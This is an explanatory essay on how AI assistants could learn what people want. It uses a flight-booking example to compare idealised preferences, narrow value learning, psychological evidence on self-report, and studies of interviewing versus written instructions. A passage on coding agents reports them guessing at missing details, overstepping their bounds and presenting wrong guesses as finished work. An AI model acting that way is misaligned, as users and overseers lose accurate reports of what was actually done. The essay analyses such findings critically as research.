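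Another difficulty is that different ways of idealising a person can give different results. If Ana knew more, she might take the night flight. If she were more the person she wishes she were, she might worry about her carbon emissions and take the train. The designers have to decide how far to apply each change, and in what order. They also have to decide which influences to allow. Arbital warns that a superintelligence might find something like a pattern of rotating spirals that changes a person's mind without giving her a reason. Arbital would exclude such tricks by standards that the person herself would endorse, but her standards may change as the AI idealises her.

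Yudkowsky would begin with the present self's standards, then repeat the process with the standards the improved self would choose. He doesn't know whether different reasonable starting points would lead to the same result, and he admits that the programmers' choices may make a huge difference. Under CEV, designers would therefore still influence the goal, but through technical definitions that outsiders would find harder to read and dispute than a rule such as "book the cheapest flight".

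The model of a person may also be wrong. Hibbard concedes that looking around a simulated future is different from living in it, and that real human preferences don't meet the mathematical conditions for a utility function. He replies that every sane person would give human extinction a rating close to the minimum, so the system would avoid it. He adds in his book that averaging over many people should cancel out much of the inconsistency in individual ratings. These replies are more reassuring about disasters than about close decisions, and they don't help with errors that most people share, such as overrating a future that is more exciting to visit than to live in.

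Very accurate models of people cause problems. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be conscious. Yudkowsky would keep the simulations too crude to be conscious and predict the wishes of humanity as a whole, though he worries that limiting them this way might bias the result. Hibbard describes his own design as intrusive and manipulative, and thinks any form of superhuman AI probably would be. He suggests a contract in which people agree to be modelled in exchange for having their values count.

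Finally, the scheme needs a very capable AI before anyone has settled its goals. Separating the observer from the actor partly addresses this, but the proof about the observer applies to a mathematical definition, and Hibbard acknowledges that the design is "not practically computable". The observer also learns from human-level assistants that Hibbard assumes are already safe. He argues that each would talk to only one person and so couldn't learn enough about society to threaten it, but building safe assistants of that ability is a large part of the original problem.

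Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of Yudkowsky's proposal, reserves CEV for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can give it complicated goals. Developers need a different target until they can meet those conditions.

### Christiano's narrow value learning

The AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a more modest target in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. At the narrow extreme, an AI learns the small goals a person is pursuing now, such as making an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating others. It may correct mistakes she would recognise as mistakes, but it doesn't pursue wildly different short-term goals, even if it thinks they would serve her deeper values. At the ambitious extreme, it learns what she wants in the very long run, well enough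 to keep pursuing it if she died tomorrow.

Christiano thinks the ambitious version is very hard. It has to give answers where people are uncertain and inconsistent, such as on how to weigh their own welfare against that of others, and in many such cases he doubts there is a single thing the person wants. It also has to cover situations unlike any people have faced. He says it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power.

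One worry about narrow learning is that an AI will eventually make much better long-term plans than people can, but helping with appointments won't have taught it which plans to prefer. Christiano replies that some of people's narrower wishes can guide long-term plans. People want to stay in effective control of their AI systems, to gain resources and influence, and to understand the world and their own wishes better. An AI could use all its abilities to pursue these aims while leaving the ultimate goals to the people it serves. It would have to learn what "meaningful control" is, but it wouldn't have to settle what makes a good life. It could also keep asking questions as circumstances changed.

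For Ana, this would mean that the assistant gets her to the presentation on time, prefers a ticket she can cancel, and tells her what it has booked. It can do all of this without knowing what an ideally wise Ana would think about sleep, money or emissions. If the assistant is wrong about her deeper wishes, she can still change the booking.

Christiano also thinks an AI that learns only people's narrow wishes could help them reflect. It might not know what someone would conclude about a hard moral question, but it could help her avoid errors while she thinks about it, and give her more time, advisers and better tools. People could then define a good outcome as one they would judge good after extensive deliberation of this kind. He admits that nobody yet understands well how much narrow learning would help control a superintelligence.

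### Helping people to reflect

Will MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, wants AI systems to support reflection in a similar way. In an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in February 2026, he suggested training them to help users think about their values and consider how their actions affect others. He favours giving AI broad "prosocial drives" over having it promote a particular moral view. He also wants society to remain able to steer towards something better, because locking in today's best guesses could make unseen errors permanent.

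Yudkowsky also worries about locking in present errors, but MacAskill relies more on living people to do the reflecting. MacAskill told Wiblin that any single actor would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting. He also thinks good reflection tends to come from dealing with other people, and that someone with total power is less likely to reflect well.

Ana's case shows when helping her reflect is better than deciding for her. Suppose she wants to arrive rested, so the day flight is worth 9. The night flight is worth 0 if she lies awake and 10 if she sleeps, because she then arrives rested and also saves money. Based on data from her watch, the assistant estimates an 80% chance that she would sleep. Suppose also that seeing the data would let Ana tell whether she would sleep, perhaps because she remembers taking a pill on those two flights. Reading the message is a burden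 of 0.5, as before.

| What the assistant does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Books the day flight, as she wishes now | 9.0 |
| Books the night flight, as it predicts a better-informed Ana would wish | 0.8 × 10 = 8.0 |
| Shows her the data and lets her choose | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9 − 0.5 = 9.3 |

With these numbers, showing Ana the data is the best choice when the assistant is between 50% and about 94% confident that she would sleep. Above that, booking the night flight without asking is slightly better. But the calculation leaves out any value Ana places on making the decision herself, and it assumes that the assistant's confidence is accurate.

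Yudkowsky recommends similar restraint between people. A helpful friend shouldn't act on a guess that goes beyond what the other person would readily agree with. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his answer. Yudkowsky thinks machines need different precautions, because a genie that warned Fred and then granted a fatal wish anyway would still have killed him.

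Helping someone reflect also influences her. Wiblin suggested to MacAskill that many people find it creepy for an AI to weigh what they ask for against its own plan to improve them, and that they would like it even less if its designers had a very different philosophy. MacAskill answered that an AI can often nudge people in ways they would consider better if they were able to reflect. The AI still has to predict what they would think on reflection, though a person who is shown the reasons can reject the prediction. Ana can reject it only if the assistant shows her the evidence on both sides, and an agency that earns more from day flights may prefer that the assistant never mention her watch.

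## Whether people can say what they want

An assistant that shows Ana the data from her watch still has to rely on what she says next. Writing a goal down and answering an interviewer's questions both assume that people know what they want well enough to report it. For almost fifty years, psychologists have been finding reasons to doubt this.

Three doubts about whether people can say what they want are easy to confuse, but each calls for a different kind of assistant. Ana may want to arrive rested without being able to say so. She may have no view about rest until somebody asks, and form one while answering. Or she may want both rest and a low price, and answer according to whichever wish is stronger at the time.

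### The reasons people give

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when they asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

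In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Pairs like this one doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answer. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked specifically about the word pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect.

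Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people who explain a choice usually apply a theory about what causes such choices, rather than observing what caused their own. Their explanations are right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible. In one experiment, students read a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to how moving they found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had made the scene more moving. Students who hadn't read the description predicted much the same, so the readers' reports about themselves were no better than an outsider's guess.

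Nisbett and Wilson had looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people might do better if they were coached, or interrupted in the middle of a decision. Critics have since faulted the statistics in several of the studies. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects instead that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the deciding itself. On that view, a shopper may know that she compared the stockings and settled on the fourth pair, even if she doesn't know why it seemed the best.

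These experiments mostly concern people's reasons for their choices. If Ana is always happier on day flights but gives the wrong reason, an assistant that asks only which flight she wants will still book the right one. An assistant that asks for her reason and applies it to the next trip will go wrong. But position changed what the shoppers chose as well as what they said about it, so even the answer to "which of these do you prefer?" can depend on the layout of the list.

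### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that people constantly cite Nisbett and Wilson, but that no research programme was continuing their work. Johansson and Hall's group had begun one a year earlier with an experiment that tests individuals as well as group averages.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times per participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants immediately objected to only 13% of the 354 swaps, and to no more than 27% even when the faces looked quite different and there was no time limit. Most people explained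 the choices they hadn't made as confidently, and in as much detail, as their real ones. Some praised features that only the rejected face had.

Later experiments have replicated the effect, but psychologists disagree about what it means. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) argues that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and a program swapped eight of each person's choices. Ten participants never objected. When the experimenters later revealed the trick, those ten identified an average of 6.7 trials as swapped, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened at swapped pictures, including many they hadn't objected to. The evidence was weaker for faces, where participants could later identify only 29% of the unreported swaps, compared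 with 83% for photographs.

The Swedish laboratory that discovered choice blindness disputes the idea that people are just being polite. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) cite several studies that found no link between choice blindness and the wish to make a good impression. They also gave their own participants a button labelled "I actually prefer the other face", and the participants still accepted 77% of the swapped faces.

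The experiment closest to AI training is in Wu's preprint *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Developers often train language models on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. Wu gave 50 people this task and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. One participant preferred an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. When Wu presented the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, as the participant's choice, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

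| Experiment | People | What they chose between | Swaps they reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | 120 | Faces on cards | 13% immediately, at most 26% in all |
| Vogel and colleagues | 80 | Faces on a screen, with a button for objecting | 23% |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, first experiment | 41 | Colour photographs on a screen | 56% immediately, 92% in all |
| *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, second experiment | 23 | Faces on a screen | 60% immediately, 72% in all |
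| Wu | 50 | Two answers from an AI | 9% |

The rates vary too much for a single figure to describe how well people monitor their choices. It is also unclear whether the effect shows that people don't know their own wishes, a question Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019) discuss in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?* Someone who loses track of which face she picked is mistaken about a recent event, but she may still have had a real preference when she picked it. Similarly, Wu's participants had recorded their real choice before the swap, and ordinary training involves no such swap.

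The experiments do undermine the use of a person's agreement as a check. Suppose the assistant books the wrong flight by mistake and writes, "Here is the night flight you chose." Ana may accept this, and even explain why she chose it. The assistant doesn't learn of its mistake, whether she failed to notice it or noticed and said nothing. It would learn more by asking which flight she had wanted before showing her the ticket.

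Some evidence suggests that careful interviewing helps. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the face experiment with one change. For some choices, an interviewer handed the card back face down and guided the participant through the moment of choosing, asking what she had seen, heard and felt. Participants noticed 80% of the swaps after these interviews, while the results without them were similar to those of Johansson and colleagues. This supports asking people what they want, although participants needed a trained interviewer's help to recall even a simple choice between two faces.

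### Preferences that form during the answer

So far, Ana could still have had a definite preference that she misreported or forgot. The classic evidence that people may not have one comes from the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who offered people pairs of bets in the early 1970s. One bet gave a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. This is called a preference reversal, because people ranked the same bets in opposite orders depending on how they were asked.

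The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments were at fault, so they ran their own in 1979, with real money. They found the reversals again. Economists have since argued over whether the cause is inconsistent preferences or the procedure for getting people to name a price. Either way, an interviewer has a problem, because the answer may depend on how the question is asked. If one assistant asks Ana to pick between two flights and another asks how much more she would pay for the day flight, they may reach opposite conclusions about which flight she prefers.

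Many psychologists explain such results by saying that people construct preferences when they need them rather than recalling them. An answer can also change what someone wants later. In one condition of the experiment by Vogel and colleagues, the program forced the mouse cursor towards the face the participant didn't want, then displayed the face she did want. Participants rejected that face 59% of the time, and were significantly less likely to choose it when they saw the pair again. But after an ordinary swap, the change in later choices was too small to distinguish from chance.

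Suppose Ana has no settled view and picks whichever consideration the assistant mentions first. The assistant, unaware of this, still assumes that her answers are right four times in five. If it asks "price or rest?", she says "price", and it raises its probability that she cares only about price from 0.7 to 0.90. If it asks "rest or price?", she says "rest", and it lowers that probability from 0.7 to 0.37 and books the day flight. The order of the two words determines the booking because the assistant treats an effect of its own wording as evidence of what Ana wants.

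Asking in both orders would expose the problem, because the two answers would contradict each other and the probability would return to 0.7. But an assistant whose only candidate goals are "price" and "rest" would attribute the contradiction to chance, because it has no way to represent a traveller who hasn't made up her mind. Its designers would need to add that possibility and decide how the assistant should respond. Giving her information and time to think is probably better than asking a third question.

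Constructed answers also matter if developers train a model on a large number of them. Wu tested this by reversing some of the judgements used to train reward models, which learn to score answers the way people would. Reversing about 16% of the judgements halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small model, and the same drop in a larger model took about 33%. Accuracy, the usual test, barely showed the problem, falling by less than one percentage point in the smaller model when 10% of the judgements were reversed. When half were reversed, picking the highest-scoring answer from a batch was no better than picking at random, yet the scores still rose with the size of the batch.

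Reversing the closest judgements did far more damage than reversing the clearest ones, which is worrying because the wording of a question probably matters most in close cases. But Wu reversed the judgements artificially, so the experiment doesn't show how many real judgements would change if someone worded the question differently.

### People in conflict with themselves

A person can also have clear, stable wishes that contradict each other. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, gives the example of a drug addict who wants the drug and also wants not to want it. He also describes a test in which children point at either a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and receive the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule. A machine that learned only from their choices would infer that they prefer fewer treats.

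Sotala adds that wanting something and liking it depend on separate processes in the brain, and that researchers can suppress one without affecting the other. He suspects that what people like is closer to their values than what they only crave, but calls this a preliminary conjecture.

*The self-unalignment problem*, an online essay, argues that most plans for AI have no explicit way of handling such conflicts. The essay describes a person as a set of parts with different goals, plus a process that turns those goals into action. An AI could serve the output of that process. If asked to make someone more productive at work, it might make him stop caring about his friends, family and sport. Or the AI could serve the parts directly and combine their goals in its own, better-informed way. If asked to find a holiday for a couple, it might decide that the user secretly wants to leave her partner,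 and book somewhere horrible to provoke a quarrel.

A third possibility is to learn a model of the whole person and then make every part of it more capable. The essay objects that some values are easier to represent or compute than others, so the result may depend more on the method than on what the person wanted. It argues that Yudkowsky's proposal of idealised preferences addresses the right problem but is too vague to build.

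Each of the three doubts affects stating, asking and watching differently:

| | Stating a goal | Asking | Watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| People have goals they can't describe | The statement leaves things out | People can judge particular cases better than they can give rules or reasons | Choices can show what words leave out, if the system knows how people make mistakes |
| People form preferences while answering | The statement fixes a view formed on one occasion | The question partly creates the answer | Choices depend on how someone presented the options |
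| People have conflicting goals | The system serves whichever wish produced the statement | The answer depends on which wish is stronger at the time | The system serves the wish that usually wins, which may be the one the person regrets |

Watching looks best in the first row, but the problems in the other two rows still apply to it. A stated goal has an advantage in the last row, because someone who knows that she gives in to temptation can write an instruction in advance, such as "never book me a flight that leaves before six, whatever I say at midnight". An assistant that kept updating on her latest behaviour would defeat the purpose of that instruction.

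### Judging after hearing the arguments

The plan that Irving and Askell put forward in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* depends on people answering questions about what they want, but they don't expect direct answers to be reliable. They give four reasons:

1. People are biased, for example in favour of their own group, and a direct question tends to get a quick judgement when a slow, careful one would be better.
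2. They may lack the knowledge. Deciding whether an injury counts as medical malpractice can require detailed medicine and law.
3. They may lack the capacity to work out the answer. Nobody can design the best transport system for a city in their head.
4. The right answer may depend on the community. In a trust game, one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. What counts as a proper share can vary from place to place. Asking previous players how much someone *should* return may reveal the local standard, while asking how much most people *do* return may not.

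Their remedy is to have the system ask a person whether she prefers A or B in light of an argument, rather than just which she prefers. In their debate scheme, two AI systems supply the arguments. They hope that the person judging can follow and check reasoning she couldn't have produced herself, and that an honest debater can point out a bias she would be willing to correct.

Irving and Askell admit that debate could also make things worse. A judge who enjoys hearing her prejudices confirmed would reward the debater who confirms them. They suspect that debate improves the answers of judges above a certain ability and worsens those of judges below it, but this is only an intuition. To find out, they propose experiments with people as the debaters, so that researchers needn't wait for machines that are capable enough.

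Debate addresses the second and third reasons, because an argument can supply a missing fact or break a hard problem into steps. It helps less if Ana has no preference until she answers, because the more persuasive debater may then create her preference instead of uncovering it. Irving and Askell consider defining the right answer by a person's idealised preferences, but they quote the economist Robert Sugden's warning that a human being is not a perfectly rational creature trapped inside an "error-prone psychological shell". Removing a person's errors may therefore not leave a single true preference.

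### The objection to preferences

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think preferences are the wrong target even when people can report them. Their main complaint is that a preference ranks two options without giving the reason. If the assistant knows only that Ana prefers the day flight, it can't tell which flight to book next month. If she chose it because of her morning presentation, she may want the night flight when her morning is free, but if she is afraid of flying in the dark, she will still want the day flight.

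Sotala gives an example from American law, which once held that a landowner controlled everything above the land, to an indefinite height. Once aeroplanes existed, a machine that had learned only this rule would have let landowners sue airlines for flying over their land. Congress instead declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change made sense because it did landowners little harm and made air travel possible, and that people could see this only if they knew what the old rule was for.

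A second complaint is that people hold values they can't measure on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank them and yet not find them equally good. If they were equally good, a small bonus in either country would decide her choice, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have machines model such a decision in stages. The person judges the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against each other where she can, and then decides. Where she can't weigh them, the system should leave the options unranked.

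They conclude that an assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant, because one person's preferences change over time and conflict between situations. They also think everyone with a stake in the role should help negotiate those norms. In Ana's case, the norms might require the assistant to mention the appointment in her calendar and forbid it to word questions in a way that sells more day flights. They would be most useful when she has no settled view, because the assistant then has no preference to satisfy but can still help her form one fairly or unfairly.

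### What preferences have in their favour

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the reliance on preferences, but they concede that utility functions can take account of long histories, such as whether someone kept a promise, and are useful in practice because they are compact. They also accept that learning a reward can suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. Booking a flight is such a task, since most travellers can put a rough price on a night's sleep.

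The norms of a role also leave much undecided. A good assistant books the flight that suits the client, but to know which flight that is, the assistant has to learn what she prefers. And if users, companies and the public are to agree on the norms themselves, somebody has to ask them what they would accept. Their answers will depend on wording and conflicting wishes, just as Ana's do.

Relying on people's preferences also protects them from other people's judgement. Sotala says one strength of the concept is that economists can model someone's choices without knowing the reasons for them. Similarly, an assistant can book Ana a night flight without deciding whether her reasons for wanting it are good enough. If it instead followed norms that other people had negotiated, it might be allowed to overrule her for her own good, unless one of those norms was to respect her choice.

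This defence works well for a single booking, but it doesn't explain how an assistant could apply one choice to a new situation without knowing why the person made it. The critics want machines to learn people's reasons, but Nisbett and Wilson found that people often get their reasons wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that a reason can justify a choice without having caused it. Ana may have clicked on the day flight because it was at the top of the list, and still sincerely believe that travellers should rest before a presentation.

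The assistant can use another case to test whether she will stand by that reason. Next month she has nothing on the morning after she lands, and the night flight is €90 cheaper. If she still wants the day flight, the presentation wasn't the whole reason, and the assistant shouldn't rely on it for the trip after that.

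## How well interviewing works compared with written instructions

Ana could spend five minutes either writing down what she wants from a flight or answering the assistant's questions. People can misreport or make up preferences either way, so the psychological experiments don't show which method works better. To find out, researchers let an AI system learn about people by each method, then measure how well it predicts decisions those people make afterwards.

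### An early test with 388 people

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, made this comparison on three subjects: which online articles someone would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which strings of text look like valid email addresses. People disagree about all three, so a model can't learn the right answers in training. Each of the 388 participants had up to five minutes and used one method:

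- Written prompt: the participant wrote a short paragraph describing her preferences.
- Labelled examples: she said yes or no to real articles, which the program picked either at random or to cover a range of topics. Only the group judging articles used this method.
- Edge cases: GPT-4 made up examples, such as an odd email address, and she judged them.
- Yes-or-no questions from GPT-4.
- Open questions from GPT-4.

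Participants then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgements from what they had written or said. Its score on each case was the probability it had given to the answer the person chose. Suppose Ana's assistant predicted what each customer cares about and was scored the same way. Before asking anything, it gives "price" a probability of 0.7, so it scores 0.7 with the seven customers in ten who care about price and 0.3 with the others, an average of 0.58. After one question that customers answer correctly four times in five, the average rises to about 0.71. Part of that gain comes from customers who say "price" and get the night flight they would have got anyway, so a better score doesn't always mean a better booking.

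Questions and edge cases written by GPT-4 beat written prompts in 6 of the 10 comparisons that Li, Tamkin and colleagues count, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded speed. Yes-or-no questions did better than written prompts on all three subjects, although the groups were too small to rule out chance in the bread case. For articles, these questions were also significantly better than labelled examples. The paper shows the sizes of these gains only in charts. Only 19 to 31 people used each method on each subject, so small differences are hard to distinguish from noise.

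Participants also rated the mental effort on a scale from 1 to 7. They generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a prompt, especially if they only had to say yes or no.

The people who wrote prompts were too confident in them. On average, they rated how well they had covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the new articles and 3.9 afterwards. For the bread, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. With email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written prompts than with no information about the person. That may be noise, but some participants had written rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu.

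The results suggest that people might write much better instructions if they looked at some examples first, though the study didn't test this. Seeing a few cases may help them notice what they would otherwise leave out. Ana's paragraph would probably improve if the travel agency showed her six flights before she wrote it.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's questions had changed what people wanted. They compared the later judgements of participants who had answered questions with those of participants who had written prompts, and found no overall difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check used group averages, so if a question pushed some people towards "yes" and others towards "no", those shifts would cancel out.

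### CollabLLM

In that experiment, GPT-4 was told to ask questions. An ordinary assistant has to decide whether to ask, and its training may discourage asking. Developers usually reward a chatbot for each reply separately. A clarifying question doesn't complete the task, so it tends to score worse than a confident answer based on a guess.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward. After the model proposes a reply, a second language model plays a user with a hidden goal and continues the conversation for a few turns. A program then scores the whole conversation:

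reward = task success − min(λ × length, 1) + rating

Task success measures how close the final result is to the hidden goal. The second term is a penalty for text that the user has to read and write. λ sets how fast the penalty grows, and "min" caps it at 1. The rating comes from a third language model, which scores how engaging the conversation was. The proposed reply's reward is the average reward of the conversations that could follow it. A question therefore raises the reward if the answer improves the result by more than the extra text adds to the penalty, which is close to the decision theorists' rule for when to ask a question.

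Wu, Galley and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, in this way and compared it with the original model and with the original model told to ask questions. Simulated users took part in the first tests:

| Task | Original model | Original model told to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: similarity to the target text, out of 100 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programming: share of solutions that pass | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
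| Mathematics: share of correct answers | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5% over the best alternative, but in absolute terms CollabLLM gained only two to four points. The model still failed most of the programming and mathematics problems, which is unsurprising for its size, and clarification doesn't help when a model can't solve even a clearly stated problem.

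The test with real people is more informative. Wu, Galley and colleagues had 201 online workers write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Those using CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those using the original model. Participants gave a 9 or 10 to 57% of the documents written with CollabLLM, compared with 39% for the original model.

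People also took 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the model told to ask. Judging by the two figures together, simply telling the model to ask made people about 6% slower than if it had never asked. One participant complained that this version "asked me the same questions over and over", but another had to repeat information she had already given to CollabLLM.

All participants had to talk to their assistant for at least eight turns, and they judged the quality of their own documents. Nobody wrote a full set of instructions and had the assistant work from those alone. The study is therefore good evidence that training a model to ask questions works better than telling it to, but weaker evidence about whether Ana should write a paragraph or be interviewed.

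### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

Most of the newer tests use programming tasks, because researchers can run the finished code to see whether the agent understood the job. A common method is to make a complete task description vague or incomplete and check whether the agent notices. *ClarEval* (2026) leaves out information, removes a constraint or replaces a precise phrase with a vague one. *AM-Bench* (2026) makes the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing, which gives six incomplete versions to compare with the full one.

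According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), studies of this kind have established that agents perform worse when information is missing and recover part of the loss when they can ask for it. On LHAW, a set of 285 incomplete tasks, models differed widely in how they asked. HiL-Bench penalises agents for asking needless questions and for failing to ask when they should have. In ClarEval, agents are told to ask whenever a task is unclear, so the test measures how well they find gaps that they already know to look for.

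Without such instructions, agents often don't ask. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode) harmless but incomplete instructions for operating and updating live software, and looked for actions that overstepped the agents' bounds. Across the five combinations of agent and model they tried, the agents mostly responded to missing details by guessing rather than failing. A wrong guess is harder to notice than a failure because it can look like a finished job, as when Ana's assistant reports that it has booked the cheapest flight.

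Average success rates can also hide guessing. AM-Bench points out that an agent that succeeds in one run out of three on every task has the same average as one that always succeeds on a third of the tasks and always fails on the rest. The first agent may well know how to do the work but be guessing what the request means. Asking a question would help it much more than it would help the second agent.

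The most demanding of these tests is *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), which has 100 tasks built from real Upwork freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client until it is ready to start, after which it gets no more help. One copy of the agent then writes the software, which has to pass every acceptance test. A second copy, given the same conversation, answers questions about what the client wanted, such as which cancellations qualify for a refund. Using a separate copy keeps those questions from giving hints to the one writing the software.

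| Model | Tasks that passed every test (95% interval) | Score on questions about the client's requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67% (58–76%) | 87.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63% (53–72%) | 84.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (50–69%) | 84.3% |

The other six models passed between 39% and 57% of the tasks. Across all nine models, the two scores have a correlation of 0.89. Better interviews may lead to better software, but stronger models are probably better at both interviewing and writing software, and a comparison between models can't separate the two explanations.

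The simulated client is also unusually good. It is a language model that has been given the complete requirements, and a supervisor model checks each reply before the agent sees it. Real clients forget things, change their minds and stop replying. Li, Wang and colleagues also used GPT-6 Astra to identify the requirements in the original conversations between clients and freelancers, which might favour Astra slightly, although two human reviewers checked the tasks for consistency.

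In 2023, Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested how well simulated users stand in for real ones. They had GPT-4 play people with various backgrounds and opinions, then compared the results with those from their human participants. The methods that worked better on simulated people generally also worked better on real ones in the tasks about articles and email addresses, but not in the one about moral questions. Simulated users are therefore most believable for jobs with a definite specification. They are a poor guide to a customer like Ana, who may be forming her preference as she answers.

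### What a two-hour interview can predict

The questions so far took minutes. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their life stories and their views on current issues, making up follow-up questions as it went. The same people then filled in surveys and played economic games for real money. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5 in the current version of the paper, received information about one person at a time and predicted that person's other answers.

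The main test used the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. Park, Zou and colleagues removed questions that the interview or other survey items had largely covered, and never showed the model the answer it had to predict.

| What the model knew about the person | Answers it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Age, race, politics and other demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person had written about herself | 59.7% |
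| The interview | 69.4% |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right 59.3% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, so a score near 80% is about the best anyone could expect.

The self-written paragraph is the closest thing here to written instructions, and it was almost useless. But it was brief, while the average interview ran to about 6,500 words. The survey is a fairer comparison. It used fixed questions with no follow-ups and predicted people's answers as well as the interview did, which is evidence against the idea that adaptive questioning makes interviews useful. It may matter more that someone has thought of the right topics and got the person to cover them. Park, Zou and colleagues note that surveys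 have an advantage at predicting other survey answers, and they found that the two sources contain partly different information. The interview was more informative about people's work, background and religion, and the survey about their attitudes.

Neither demographic facts nor the interview helped the model predict choices in the economic games, in which players decided, for example, how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by an average of 0.27 with only demographic facts and 0.28 with the interview. Predicting the average choice for everybody was also off by 0.28. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Even with the two-hour interview, the model overestimated how much people would act to maximise their own earnings.

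So the interviews were better at predicting what people said than what they did when money was at stake. Buying a flight isn't much like sharing money with a stranger, but an agency that interviewed Ana at length should still check its predictions against the tickets she buys.

Other researchers had criticised simulated people for being too alike and too predictable from their politics. Park, Zou and colleagues confirmed this for models given only demographic facts, whose answers varied 70% as much as real people's. Adding the interview and survey raised the figure to 87%. The simulations also exaggerated the effects in five psychology experiments, by a median factor of 8.2 with demographic facts alone and 4.9 with the fuller information. These errors matter less for an assistant serving one person than for replacing a public consultation with simulated citizens.

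### Questions in everyday use

Most figures from ordinary use come from one company, Anthropic. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examines about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It also asked more often than people interrupted it.

On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to a summary of the study reproduced by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. The software company Cosmic gives the rates as 16.4% and 7.1% of turns, where a turn is a stretch of work between one human message and the next. Those percentages fit the summary, but Anthropic's text doesn't state them and shows the comparison only in a chart, so the size of the difference is slightly less certain than the fact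 that Claude Code asks more often.

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for stopping and interrupting. These were the most common:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
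| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

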